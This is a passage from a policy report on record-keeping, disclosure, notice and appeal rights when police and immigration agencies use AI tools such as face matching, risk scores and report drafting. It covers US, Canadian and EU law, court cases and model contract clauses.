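| First draft | Kept as long as the final report | No rule | Storage, export and a link to the final report |
| Audit trail | The user and any footage used, kept as long as the final report | No rule | A log that the department can keep after the contract ends |
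| Vendor's use of data | Only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, with exceptions | No rule | A narrower version of the exceptions |

To comply with California law, a department using Draft One has to turn on draft storage and rewrite the text that officers sign. Axon's default statement has officers confirm that the report matches their "recollection", but California requires them to verify that the facts are true. Departments can add the required disclosure as a header or footer, but officers can delete it. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* directs staff to put the disclosure on every page, although the statute also allows it in the body of the report. A locked footer would enforce this better than an order to deputies.

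California's limits on data bind the vendor directly, whether or not the contract includes them, but the law lets vendors access the data for "accuracy improvement" and "system refinement". A company could argue that these words allow it to train its next model on interviews with crime victims. A department that objects to such training should ban it in the contract.

The California law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This protects officers from being held responsible for false statements generated by software. It may help a prosecutor, too, when a defence lawyer cites a difference between the draft and the report as evidence that the officer changed their account.

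Utah's law is broader than California's in one respect, because it covers any police record written with generative AI. California's covers only software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types a prompt into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report may fall outside it. Utah departments also need a policy listing which generative AI tools their staff may use. But an officer can comply with Utah's disclosure rule by typing one line, so the law gives departments little reason to demand anything new from a vendor.

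The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), as introduced, would have gone further by making police publish which safeguards they switch on in their AI tools, including minimum editing requirements and deliberately inserted errors. The Senate passed a revised version 28–0, but it failed in the House on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill (2026).

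Prosecutors can put more pressure on buyers than either statute does. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, the prosecutor's office told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI's help. A police department there would have little use for an AI drafting tool, whatever logs its contract required.

### Reports and legal work in immigration enforcement

Neither state law governs ICE or CBP. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted in a footnote that an agent had asked ChatGPT to write a report from a brief sentence and several images. In her view, using ChatGPT this way undermines agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Fortune, 2025).

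Ellis had reason to look for an explanation for discrepancies such as agents writing that a cyclist threw a bicycle at them, when video showed agents taking a protester's bicycle and throwing it aside. But she cited only one instance of an agent using ChatGPT, and she didn't find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error. An appeals court later threw out her order restricting agents' use of force. Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) quotes the court calling the order "overbroad" and noting that the underlying case had been dismissed.

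The judge knew the agent had used ChatGPT only because the agent's body camera had filmed the exchange. An agency that buys a drafting tool can require the vendor to save every prompt and answer. If an agent uses a personal chatbot account, the agency may have no contract that covers it and no right to see the history. CBP's rule that staff should verify AI-generated content, which Fast Company quotes, wouldn't fill that gap, because it doesn't require them to record what they checked or keep the original text. A better order would let agents draft reports only with tools that log their use.

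ICE has also begun to look for AI e-discovery software to help its lawyers with litigation, investigations and other legal matters, as Wilkers (2026) reports in *ICE wants AI to take on more of its legal workload*. This software sorts large collections of documents to find those that matter to a case, so it could affect whether other records reach a court. If it rates an email about a wrongful arrest as irrelevant, perhaps no lawyer will read the email, and the other side won't know it exists. ICE could require the vendor to save the search instructions and each document's rating, and ICE's lawyers could read a random sample of the rejected documents. A judge could then see how much the software had missed.

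A contract needs a minimum retention period for search logs and a maximum for biometric data. ICE also wants software that builds voice profiles from detainees' recorded phone calls, which would capture the people they call as well. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, found that when a vendor asked in October how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency answered that it had not specified a period. A log of who searched a voice and why protects the people on the call, but keeping their voice data permanently mostly exposes them to more searches.

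### Redacted model cards and trade secrets

A log records what a system did in one case. To judge whether that output was trustworthy, a reader also needs to know how well the system performs in general. Developers often summarise this in a **model card**, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data and performance.

CBP has such documents, called model cards, but has released very little of them. FedScoop's *Customs and Border Protection says AI model cards are ‘law enforcement privileged’* describes a reporter's request for the cards for two tools, one that flags unusual passports and one that identifies goods from images. CBP blacked out nearly everything, including the passport model's performance and the goods model's intended use. It argued that the details would help people evade its checks. But one page it left readable shows that the passport tool uses the passport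 number, issue date, date of birth and issuing country.

CBP's argument is reasonable for some of this material. A smuggler could use a list of the patterns that trigger an alert. But a smuggler would probably gain little from knowing how often the tool flags genuine passports by mistake, and travellers have good reason to want that figure. A breakdown by country might reveal where the checks are weakest, but CBP could publish the overall rate. The State Department and the Federal Aviation Administration have released similar documents. Alex Howard, a transparency advocate, told FedScoop that CBP's redactions looked too broad and might not survive a challenge.

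He had expected CBP to cite business secrets instead. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold commercial information when it held that the information counts as confidential at least where a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A contract that promises to keep all the vendor's documents secret could provide that assurance for the vendor's error rates.

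Courts have dealt with trade secrets in different ways. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing although the score's maker would not reveal how it weighted the factors. The court required a written warning about the secrecy. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of software that analyses DNA, under an order that barred them from sharing it.

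New Jersey's solution suits source code, which a rival could copy. Logs from a single case seldom need that much protection, because a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a search returned one man with a score of 94. Before signing, a buyer should have the vendor list its trade secrets and agree that logs and test results are not among them. Otherwise the vendor can wait until a court asks for the file to claim that they are trade secrets.

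### Log duties in the EU AI Act

From December 2027, suppliers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to build in automatic logs. The AI Act leaves most of the contents open, but logs for remote biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Police who search for a face after the event must also document each use in the case file.

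That covers several rows of the table near the start of this section, but the minimum list for biometric systems doesn't include the score, the software version or the reviewer's reasons. Police and border agencies will have to specify those items themselves.

The supplier and the agency must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The six-month minimum is too short. A man detained in March might find a lawyer in September and learn that the supplier had deleted the log the week before. He could still find out how the system worked in general, because suppliers must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but that would not show what the system did in his case.

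The EU's Law Enforcement Directive already requires police to log when someone consults or discloses personal data in an automated system, and the logs must make it possible to establish why. They can reveal an improper search, but they do not have to include the AI's output.

### A specimen records clause

This clause covers records of face matching, risk scores and generated reports. It gives the agency these records, lets the agency pass them on, and sets minimum and maximum periods for keeping them.

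> (a) For every output, the System shall record the input as submitted, all results with their scores, the software version and settings, the user, the time, and each reviewer's decision and reasons. (b) For generated text, the System shall also keep everything the user typed or dictated to produce it, every draft the System generated, and the final text. (c) If an output contributes to a stop, search, arrest, detention or decision about a person, the Vendor shall keep the record for as long as the Agency keeps the case file, and for at least six years. (d) Otherwise the Vendor shall delete any face image, voice recording or biometric profile after 90 days and the rest of the record after two years. (e) The Vendor shall suspend deletion when the Agency gives notice of a complaint, investigation or lawsuit. (f) The Vendor shall deliver any record within ten working days of the Agency's request,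 or within two if the person concerned is in detention, in a format that needs no special software and at no extra charge. (g) The Agency may give records to the person concerned, that person's lawyer, a court or an oversight body. The Vendor shall not claim inputs, outputs, scores, version numbers or test results as trade secrets. (h) No user or administrator may switch off recording. Before the contract ends, the Vendor shall transfer all records to the Agency.

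The six years in (c) match the general deadline for suing the US government. Many claims have shorter deadlines, including two years to file an administrative claim for most injuries caused by federal employees, but a deportation case can stay open longer than that. The 90 days in (d) give a supervisor time to examine searches that led nowhere, such as an officer's search for a former partner. The agency has to tell the vendor which outputs led to action, and the software could prompt the user for this information before the 90 days run out.

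Paragraph (b) would require Axon to store the notes that Draft One now discards. Without them, nobody can separate what the officer reported from what the software made up. Officers may object that they write these notes quickly and informally, as Axon encourages them to. If they knew that a court might read the notes, they would probably write more carefully, and the product would save them less time.

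Vendors will probably object more to (g) than to the cost of storage, because a published error rate can lose them sales. An agency that has to compromise could accept a court order limiting who sees the test results, but should insist on full access to the record of the individual case. A US federal agency can't destroy federal records until the National Archives has approved its retention periods, so it should check the periods in (d) against its approved schedule before it signs.

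## Notice and appeal for the person affected

A complete record helps the person affected only if they know it exists and can use it to challenge the decision. Agencies give public notice that they use a certain kind of AI, usually through an inventory or register. They give individual notice when they tell a person that they used AI on them. An appeal puts the decision in front of someone who can change it. DHS's public inventory lists ICE's use of Mobile Fortify to scan faces, but a woman whose photograph returned the wrong name won't learn of the error there. If nobody tells her, she will probably challenge something else about her case.

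### What M-25-21 dropped

From 1 December 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, required US federal agencies to give individual notice for AI that affects people's rights. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum on 3 April 2025, so the duty lasted about four months.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
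|---|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Published every year | Published every year, with updates encouraged in between | Stayed |
| Plain-language description | Each entry explains what the system does | No rule | Dropped |
| Notice to people using a service | "Reasonable and timely notice" if the AI is likely to affect them | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Notice of an adverse decision | The agency tells the person, gives a contact and explains any right to appeal | No rule | Dropped |
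| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except in criminal investigations and work against fraud or cyberattacks | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Human reconsideration | Timely, where practicable | Timely, when appropriate | Stayed |
| Appeal | A way to contest the AI's negative effects, where practicable | "A chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate" | Stayed |
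| If an appeal is impossible | The agency creates another form of human oversight | No specific substitute | Dropped |
| Burden on the person | No unnecessary burden | No unnecessary burden | Stayed |

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a narrowing from broad human review and opt-out rights to appeals. That slightly understates what survived, since OMB still promises "timely human review" in M-25-21. The bigger loss is the notice that would prompt someone to ask for that review. An agency can now offer an appeal to everyone affected by an AI-enabled decision without telling any of them that AI was used.

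Oddly, M-25-21 mentions telling individuals about the AI only for pilots, which are exempt from the seven minimum practices. People in a pilot should, when possible, be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. ICE's licence-plate reader is now officially a pilot, but drivers can hardly opt out of a roadside camera, so "when possible" probably removes the duty in that case.

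M-24-10 would not have solved the problem for police and immigration work either. Its notice rule covered an "adverse decision or action" resulting from the AI, and an agency could have argued that an arrest resulted from the officer's judgment. Its public notice rule also exempted sensitive law enforcement information. The Brennan Center had criticised similar wording in earlier federal AI policy as a limit that "can too easily defeat transparency". But M-24-10 did make notice to the affected person the default, which M-25-21 does not.

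Both memorandums let agencies use an existing appeal process instead of building a new one. This saves money and spares people a second set of forms. It works if the existing process lets the person question the AI output, but immigration court often doesn't allow that, as described below.

Because DHS determined that ELITE is not high-impact, ICE owes no appeal under M-25-21 to someone it finds through the tool.

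### How well DHS's inventory works as notice

The inventory is the main public notice that remains. Its January 2026 edition named the Japanese company NEC as a supplier of Mobile Fortify's face matching, which the public would not otherwise have known. But Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* found that DHS describes its low-risk office tools plainly while spreading its enforcement systems across several components' entries, without explaining how they work together.

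DHS's public AI inventory has been incomplete for years. Lawfare reports that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to records that three immigrant-rights groups obtained through a lawsuit. CBP's figures were closer, with 62 active systems in the internal records and about 60 later listed publicly. EconoTimes reports that DHS's inspector general found 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification.

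In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's new inventory contained the required information. Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards the Trump administration had set. They also objected that the inventory doesn't give the public enough detail to assess the risks and effects of particular systems, which is a different question from whether it contains the required information.

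The entry for Mobile Fortify includes a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights. EconoTimes quotes the answer as "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results from that monitoring and no error rate. ICE also states there that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. If a person wrongly matched by the app complained to ICE, the official handling the complaint would have to ask CBP how the match came about.

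Public AI inventories can also be out of date or list no appeal process. ICE began using translation software for immigration interviews in June 2025, but the January 2026 inventory still listed it as not yet deployed. According to FedScoop, DHS corrected the entry in July 2026. Someone who thought a machine had mistranslated their interview in autumn 2025 could have checked the inventory and wrongly concluded that ICE wasn't using one. In the same update, DHS marked the appeal process as "not applicable" for Answer Engine, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool that it had just rated high-impact. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that such a tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from travelling.

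DHS did not reply when FedScoop asked about these changes in July. In October an ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's use of AI "is subject to applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements". That statement concerned the Thomson Reuters contract and did not address the gaps in the inventory.

Two kinds of privacy document can supplement the inventory. A privacy impact assessment explains what personal data a system collects and why, and a privacy threshold analysis is the shorter form an agency uses to decide whether it needs a full assessment. EPIC and its allies complained in November 2025 that ICE had made no full assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify. The threshold analysis became public, and Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes its statement that ICE gives people no opportunity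 "to decline or consent". ICE keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those that match nobody, and agents may photograph US citizens. These facts would be useful to a person being photographed, but M-25-21 does not require the agent to mention them.

### A defendant identified by a face match

Suppose software matches a man to a shop's video of a robbery, a witness then picks him from a line-up, and police arrest him. The prosecution's file contains the witness statement. His lawyer needs to know that the software match came first, because it explains why he was in the line-up and why he resembles the robber.

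The *Washington Post* reviewed records of more than a thousand investigations and reported in October 2024 that police officers frequently left face recognition out of their public reports. Some wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means". A lawyer can't tell from that phrase which method they used.

The US Constitution gives defendants a partial remedy. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence and could affect the outcome. A list of other people who looked as much like the robber as the defendant did might qualify. But the prosecutor makes the initial decision, and the defence cannot easily dispute it without having seen the documents.

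Courts have disagreed on how far this duty reaches. Police in Florida used face recognition to identify Willie Lynch as the man who had sold drugs to undercover officers, but did not give him the photographs of the other possible matches. A state appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018 because he had not shown that those photographs would probably have changed the verdict. The jury could compare Lynch with the photograph of the dealer.

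A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Arteaga* in June 2023. After an armed robbery in 2019, a local police force sent surveillance video to the New York Police Department, where an analyst made a still image, ran a search and returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from sets of photographs. The defence asked for information about every stage of that process:

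- the name and maker of the software, its source code and its error rates;
- the original image and any edits the analyst made;
- the other candidates and details of the database;
- the analyst's report and qualifications.

The trial judge refused the request. The state argued that the match was only a lead and that the witnesses had made the identification. The appeals court reversed because it found that the requested material was directly relevant to the reliability of the search and to Arteaga's guilt or innocence. It also reasoned that, because the technology was so new, nobody could tell whether the material would help him until his lawyers had seen it. That reasoning addresses the weakness in the Florida ruling, which required a defendant to show what undisclosed evidence would have proved.

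The decision binds only New Jersey's lower courts, and it came more than three years after the robbery. It also exposed a problem with contracts in which the vendor promises to help only its own customer. The New Jersey police had another city's force run the search and had no agreement with the software company, so such a promise would not have covered them.

Later rulings have not produced a general rule. In January 2025 a judge in Cleveland suppressed evidence from the search of a murder suspect's home because the police had not told the judge who issued the warrant that their identification was based on a Clearview search. Prosecutors appealed, so the ruling is weak authority for defendants elsewhere. The ruling also concerns whether police were honest with the judge who issued the warrant, so a defendant could win on that point without getting an error rate or a candidate list.

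Statutes are more dependable. Washington State requires its agencies to tell criminal defendants before trial if an agency used face recognition on them. Maryland's 2024 law requires prosecutors to disclose use of the technology during discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, and to name the system and the databases searched. Both laws require disclosure even if the defence lawyer does not suspect a match.

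Even these rules may come too late for most defendants, who plead guilty without a trial. In 2002 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* that prosecutors need not disclose evidence before a plea bargain if it only undermines a witness's credibility. A prosecutor could treat a face-search error rate as such evidence. For notice to affect the outcome, the police would have to give it with the charges, while the defendant can still decide whether to fight them.

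### A person whom ICE finds through an AI lead

Suppose ICE officers get a woman's address from ELITE and arrest her there. Immigration proceedings are civil, so she has no right to a lawyer at public expense and no *Brady* right like the robbery defendant's. The type of hearing depends on her history.

| Procedure | Who decides | What she can see or contest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal case | An immigration judge, with appeals to an administrative board and then a federal court | The evidence ICE presents against her |
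| Bond hearing | An immigration judge, if the law allows her release | Whether she is dangerous or likely to flee |
| Fast-track (expedited) removal | An immigration officer, with a supervisor's approval | No full hearing; a judge's limited review if she fears persecution or claims certain kinds of legal status |
| Reinstatement of an old removal order | An immigration officer | She can make a statement, mainly about whether the order applies to her |
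| Habeas corpus petition | A federal judge | Whether the government may lawfully detain her; the judge can order it to produce documents |

Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, not the independent federal courts. In September 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for them, held that these judges cannot grant bond to people who entered the country without inspection. Federal courts disagreed over that interpretation, and many detainees had to file habeas petitions to get any hearing about release.

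In an ordinary removal case, the statute gives her a "reasonable opportunity" to examine the evidence against her. ICE does not have to show how it found her, because it does not need to prove her address. It must prove that she is not a US citizen, which it can usually do with a passport, an old visa application or her own answers to the officers. If she entered without inspection, she then has to prove that she has a right to stay. ICE can therefore start the case from an ELITE lead without ever mentioning the lead in it.

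Form I-213, on which the arresting officer describes the encounter, is the document most likely to mention the lead. ICE's lawyers commonly file it, and immigration judges presume it reliable unless the person gives them reason to doubt it. If the form says only that officers "located the subject at her residence", she won't learn from it that software was involved. If an officer drafts the form with AI, the judge may be relying on an AI-generated account of an arrest that also began with a lead from software.

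The person affected has several ways to ask for more information, all of them weak. She can ask a judge for a subpoena, but she must show that the evidence is essential, which is difficult before she has seen it. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the western states held that people in removal proceedings are entitled to their immigration files, but the record of a search in a separate Palantir system may never be added to that file. She can make a freedom-of-information request, but the law lets ICE withhold investigative techniques, and the answer may arrive after she is deported. The Privacy Act gives only citizens and permanent residents a right to see their own records, and DHS has exempted many enforcement databases from it.

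Even if she finds out that the lead was bad, she may not be able to keep the resulting evidence out of her removal hearing. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that immigration judges generally need not exclude evidence from an unlawful arrest. The Court left open an exception for egregious violations, which some appeals courts apply, but an ordinary software error would seldom qualify. M-25-21's permission to reuse an existing appeal process therefore matters a great deal, because removal hearings decide whether a person may stay in the country, and the quality of the lead has little bearing on that decision.

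This is arguably acceptable in the woman's case, because if she has no right to be in the country, an error in how officers found her doesn't change that. But a bad lead can also harm people who never get a removal hearing, such as a family at an old address whose door officers knock on at dawn, or a citizen whom officers detain for an hour and release. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public record doesn't show what part ELITE plays in stops, arrests and detention decisions, so an outsider cannot estimate how many such people there are.

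A contract could require the software to print a short statement of the lead's source, date and confidence score, which the officer would attach to Form I-213. The person's lawyer and the judge could then ask about the lead. For people whom officers visit by mistake, the agency would need a complaints office that can look up the address and find the query that led to the visit.

### Warnings in place of disclosure

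In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high scores on a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It noted that he could check the answers and public records that the tool used, even though he could not see how it weighted them. It also held that the score must not determine the sentence, and that judges must explain the other factors supporting it. Every report containing a score must now warn the judge that:

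- the company has not disclosed how it weights the factors;
- the score describes groups of offenders, so it cannot single out a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population;
- its makers did not design it for sentencing.

The right to check the inputs is worth having. If COMPAS had listed someone else's conviction as his, Loomis could have had it corrected. Likewise, if an immigrant's risk score wrongly counted an appointment as missed, she could have it corrected if she saw the data.

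The warning is a poorer substitute for disclosure. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* note objected that it calls for scepticism without specifying how much, and that judges cannot adjust a score for a bias of unknown size. A judge who reads the same paragraph in every file may also stop noticing it. An error rate for people like the defendant would be much more useful than a general caution, and a vendor can supply that rate without revealing its formula.

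### Canada's directive and the Chinook cases

Canada's requirements for notice and explanation depend on the impact of the decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or assist the people who make them. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and must publish the result. The assessment places the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Above the lowest level, the department must tell people that a system will be used in making a decision about them. It must also give a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a refusal, under rules that get stricter as the level rises, and tell people how to challenge the decision. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

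Unlike OMB, the Canadian government covers vendors in the same document. Where a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine it, with protection against unauthorised disclosure. An official handling an appeal in Canada can rely on that right, whereas a US official has it only if the contract includes it.

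The directive has the same weakness as the American rules, in that a department decides whether its own tool is covered. Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based program, to speed up decisions on visas and permits. It shows officers data from many applications in spreadsheet rows, can highlight risk indicators and offers standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions, so it has not treated the tool as an automated decision system.

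Rejected applicants have raised Chinook in Canada's Federal Court. In *Ocran* (2022), an official's evidence showed that the department does not keep the working spreadsheets, although officers record their final reasons in the main case system. Applicants can read the stated reasons but cannot see which indicator the screen highlighted or how many other applications the officer handled alongside theirs.

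In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that software had in effect made the decision. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, a description the department disputes, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the test was whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

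That approach helps applicants, who can win by showing that the reasons don't fit the evidence, without proving anything about the software. But standard refusal wording can look reasonable in any single case. If an officer refused forty people in a morning with the same three sentences, only comparing the files would show that nobody had considered each case individually, and the court reviews one file at a time. The directive might have helped by requiring notice and an explanation, if the department had accepted that Chinook's indicators assist officers' judgment.

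### Explanations and the closed register in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an agency makes using the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then require the agency to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agency needs the supplier's help to give a useful explanation. EU or national law can make exceptions, and for police and migration systems the right depends on high-risk rules that apply from December 2027.

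Agencies must also tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. For police, the Act refers to the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets member states delay, restrict or omit information to protect an investigation. Visa applicants will therefore usually get notice, but suspects may have to wait for it.

The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but suppliers and agencies register those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section. Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise such systems can read it. The closed register is better than none, because a data-protection authority can find out what a police force runs without relying on leaks, but it gives the public no notice. DHS's inventory has faults, but it gives residents more information about such systems than a European border agency will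 have to.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what counts as a meaningful explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked how the credit agency had assessed her, but it gave her little she could use.

The court held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions required the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the woman's data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

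In a detention case, such an explanation might read: "You scored 9. Without the missed appointment on 4 May you would have scored 6, and the recommendation would have been release." The detainee could then look for proof that she had attended. This method works well for scores with a few clear inputs but poorly for face matching, because people can't act on being told that different facial features would have changed the result. The other possible matches and their scores would be more useful to a lawyer.

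The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides, rather than the company, how much the person may see. Like SCHUFA, the judgment interprets the GDPR, so it does not govern police investigations.

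### The case for secrecy, and delayed notice

Investigators have good reasons to keep some uses of AI secret. A man who learns that software has matched him to a robbery may flee, destroy evidence or threaten the witness. If ICE had to announce each address it looked up, many people would move before officers arrived. Published details of how a system works can also show people how to avoid it, which was CBP's reason for redacting its model cards.

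Notifying everyone whose photograph a search returns also raises practical problems. In the earlier example of a search through a million photographs, the software returned about ten innocent lookalikes each time. Over many searches, writing to all of them would alarm thousands of people about searches that affected nobody, and would reveal the investigation to any recipient who knew the suspect.

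These arguments justify delaying notice, and withholding it from people the agency never acted against, but they don't justify permanently withholding it from someone officers have already arrested. The arrest itself reveals far more than a notice would. US law has long taken this approach with wiretaps. A judge must ordinarily have notice sent to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, but can postpone it if investigators show good cause. Under M-24-10, agencies were to consider the timing of their notices, which left room for the same solution.

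If notice is late, the person may lose the chance to challenge the decision before it takes effect, so for detention and removal the notice has to come before the hearing. The records may also be deleted before the person is notified. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, so a notice sent after seven months could be nearly worthless. The retention period must therefore run from the notice, not from the search.

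Where secrecy must continue, someone independent can review the secret material on the person's behalf. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, a person whom the police refuse to inform can ask the data-protection authority to check whether the processing was lawful. Canada uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to contest secret evidence in some immigration cases. Both arrangements are weaker than a normal appeal because the reviewer cannot ask the person certain questions, such as where she was on a particular day, without revealing the secret. They still catch errors visible in the file, such as a wrong date of birth.

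Agencies can also disclose that they used a tool without disclosing how it works. Telling a defendant "we identified you with face recognition" reveals nothing that would help other people commit crimes, since they have probably already read about the technology in the news.

### What the vendor has to promise

The agency decides whether to tell someone and whether to change its mind. It can do neither well if the vendor's software cannot identify the affected cases or the vendor refuses to explain an output. Confidentiality terms can do the most damage. For years, US police forces bought devices that imitate phone masts under agreements not to reveal them, and prosecutors sometimes dropped charges to avoid answering a judge's questions. The following clause would go alongside the records clause in the last section:

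> (a) The System shall flag every case in which an output contributed to a stop, arrest, detention or adverse decision, and shall produce a notice stating what the System does, what kinds of data it used and how to challenge the result. (b) If the Agency delays a notice, the System shall require a named supervisor to enter a reason and an end date no more than 90 days away, and to do so again for each extension. (c) Within ten working days of a challenge, or two if the person is detained, the Vendor shall explain in plain language which data produced the output and what would have changed it. (d) The Vendor shall let an expert for the person or the court test the version that produced the output, under a protective order if the Vendor requests one. (e) If the challenge succeeds, the Vendor shall correct the data it holds, notify everyone who received the output through the System, and flag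 the error in any later result about the same person. (f) Nothing in this contract prevents the Agency from telling a court or the person concerned that it used the System. (g) These duties also apply when the Agency runs a query for another agency.

Paragraph (c) uses the test from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. For a face match, the vendor could meet this test by giving the other candidates' scores and explaining how image quality affected the result. Paragraph (g) covers the situation in *Arteaga*, where one police force ran the search and another made the arrest.

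Vendors will object most to (d), because keeping old versions working costs money, and a company that builds on another company's model may lose access to it. A buyer could accept a fixed period, such as two years after each update, and require the vendor to give notice before a version becomes unavailable, so that the agency can have any disputed outputs tested while the version still runs.

Without paragraph (e), the effect of a successful appeal can be temporary. A man who proves that he is not the robber in a video still looks like the robber, and his photograph stays in the database, so the next search may return it again. A flag would warn the next officer, but it would also keep a record that police once suspected him. Some people would rather have the agency delete everything, so the agency should let him choose between a flag and deletion.

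The agency needs to issue an order to its own staff on how to handle challenges. The official who hears a challenge should not have taken part in the original decision, and should look at the person's evidence before seeing the software's answer, since reviewers tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen. That official also needs the power to release someone or stop a removal while the challenge is pending. Otherwise, ICE could deport a woman before she wins her challenge to a false match.

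## Who can enforce the terms

A successful appeal corrects only one decision. To make an agency or vendor follow a safeguard in every case, someone needs both the power to enforce it and a reason to do so. The contract gives most of that power to the agency, but the agency's own officers are the most likely to skip a review or act on a match alone. Courts, auditors and city councils often have stronger reasons to enforce the safeguards but fewer ways to do so.

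### The agency's remedies against the vendor

Federal purchases of commercial products use standard terms, which the government rewrote in 2025. Under the new text in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), an agency may test what the vendor delivers and demand free correction of anything that doesn't meet the contract. If correction fails, the agency can seek a lower price. It must act within a reasonable time after it discovered "or should have" discovered the defect, so an agency that never tests its software may lose the right to a correction or a lower price.

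| Remedy | What the agency needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand correction | A promised feature that is missing or faulty | The right can lapse if the agency waits |
| Withhold payment | Work it has not yet accepted | Little is left to withhold if the agency paid for the year early on |
| Reduce the price | A defect the vendor cannot correct | Someone has to put a value on the missing safeguard |
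| Terminate for cause | A breach of any term, and usually a warning first | The vendor can appeal |
| Terminate for convenience | No fault by the vendor | The agency pays for work done and reasonable closing costs |
| Decline to renew | Nothing | The agency has to wait for the term to end |

Before terminating a contract for cause, an agency warns the contractor with a cure notice. The National Law Review describes this as a written notice of the contractor's failures with a set time to correct them, and advises contractors to assume that the agency is building a case for termination. If the agency terminates the contract, it must report this to a federal database of contractors' performance, which can hurt the contractor's later bids. A cure notice can therefore get a missing log or review screen fixed without anyone going to court.

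The remedies are weaker once a defect has harmed someone. Under the previous edition of the standard terms, *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023), a vendor is not liable for further losses caused by defects in products the government has accepted, unless it gave an express warranty. If faulty software mixed up two people's records and an agency paid $200,000 to settle a claim for wrongful detention, the agency ordinarily could not recover that money from the vendor.

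Very small purchases may have no such terms. Federal rules don't require written clauses for micro-purchases, which since October 2025 have generally been purchases of up to $15,000. CBP pays $15,000 for each Clearview licence, so an office that needed only one could buy it at that price with a government payment card and no written safeguards.

An agency may also not use its remedies. The contracting officer rarely sees what happens in an arrest, and the officers who do may want to keep the tool. Terminating a contract means finding a replacement, moving the data and retraining staff.

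### The 72-hour report

An agency can also learn of violations from the contractor. GSA's AI clause requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. For example, a vendor that found a subcontractor had trained a model on officers' prompts would probably have to report it.

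The agency could then stop using the model. Will reports that the June draft let the agency suspend use until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem, while the final text lets it suspend use at any time. Termination for cause takes longer. Crowell & Moring noted that the June draft first required written notice and a chance to cure, as the ordinary terms do.

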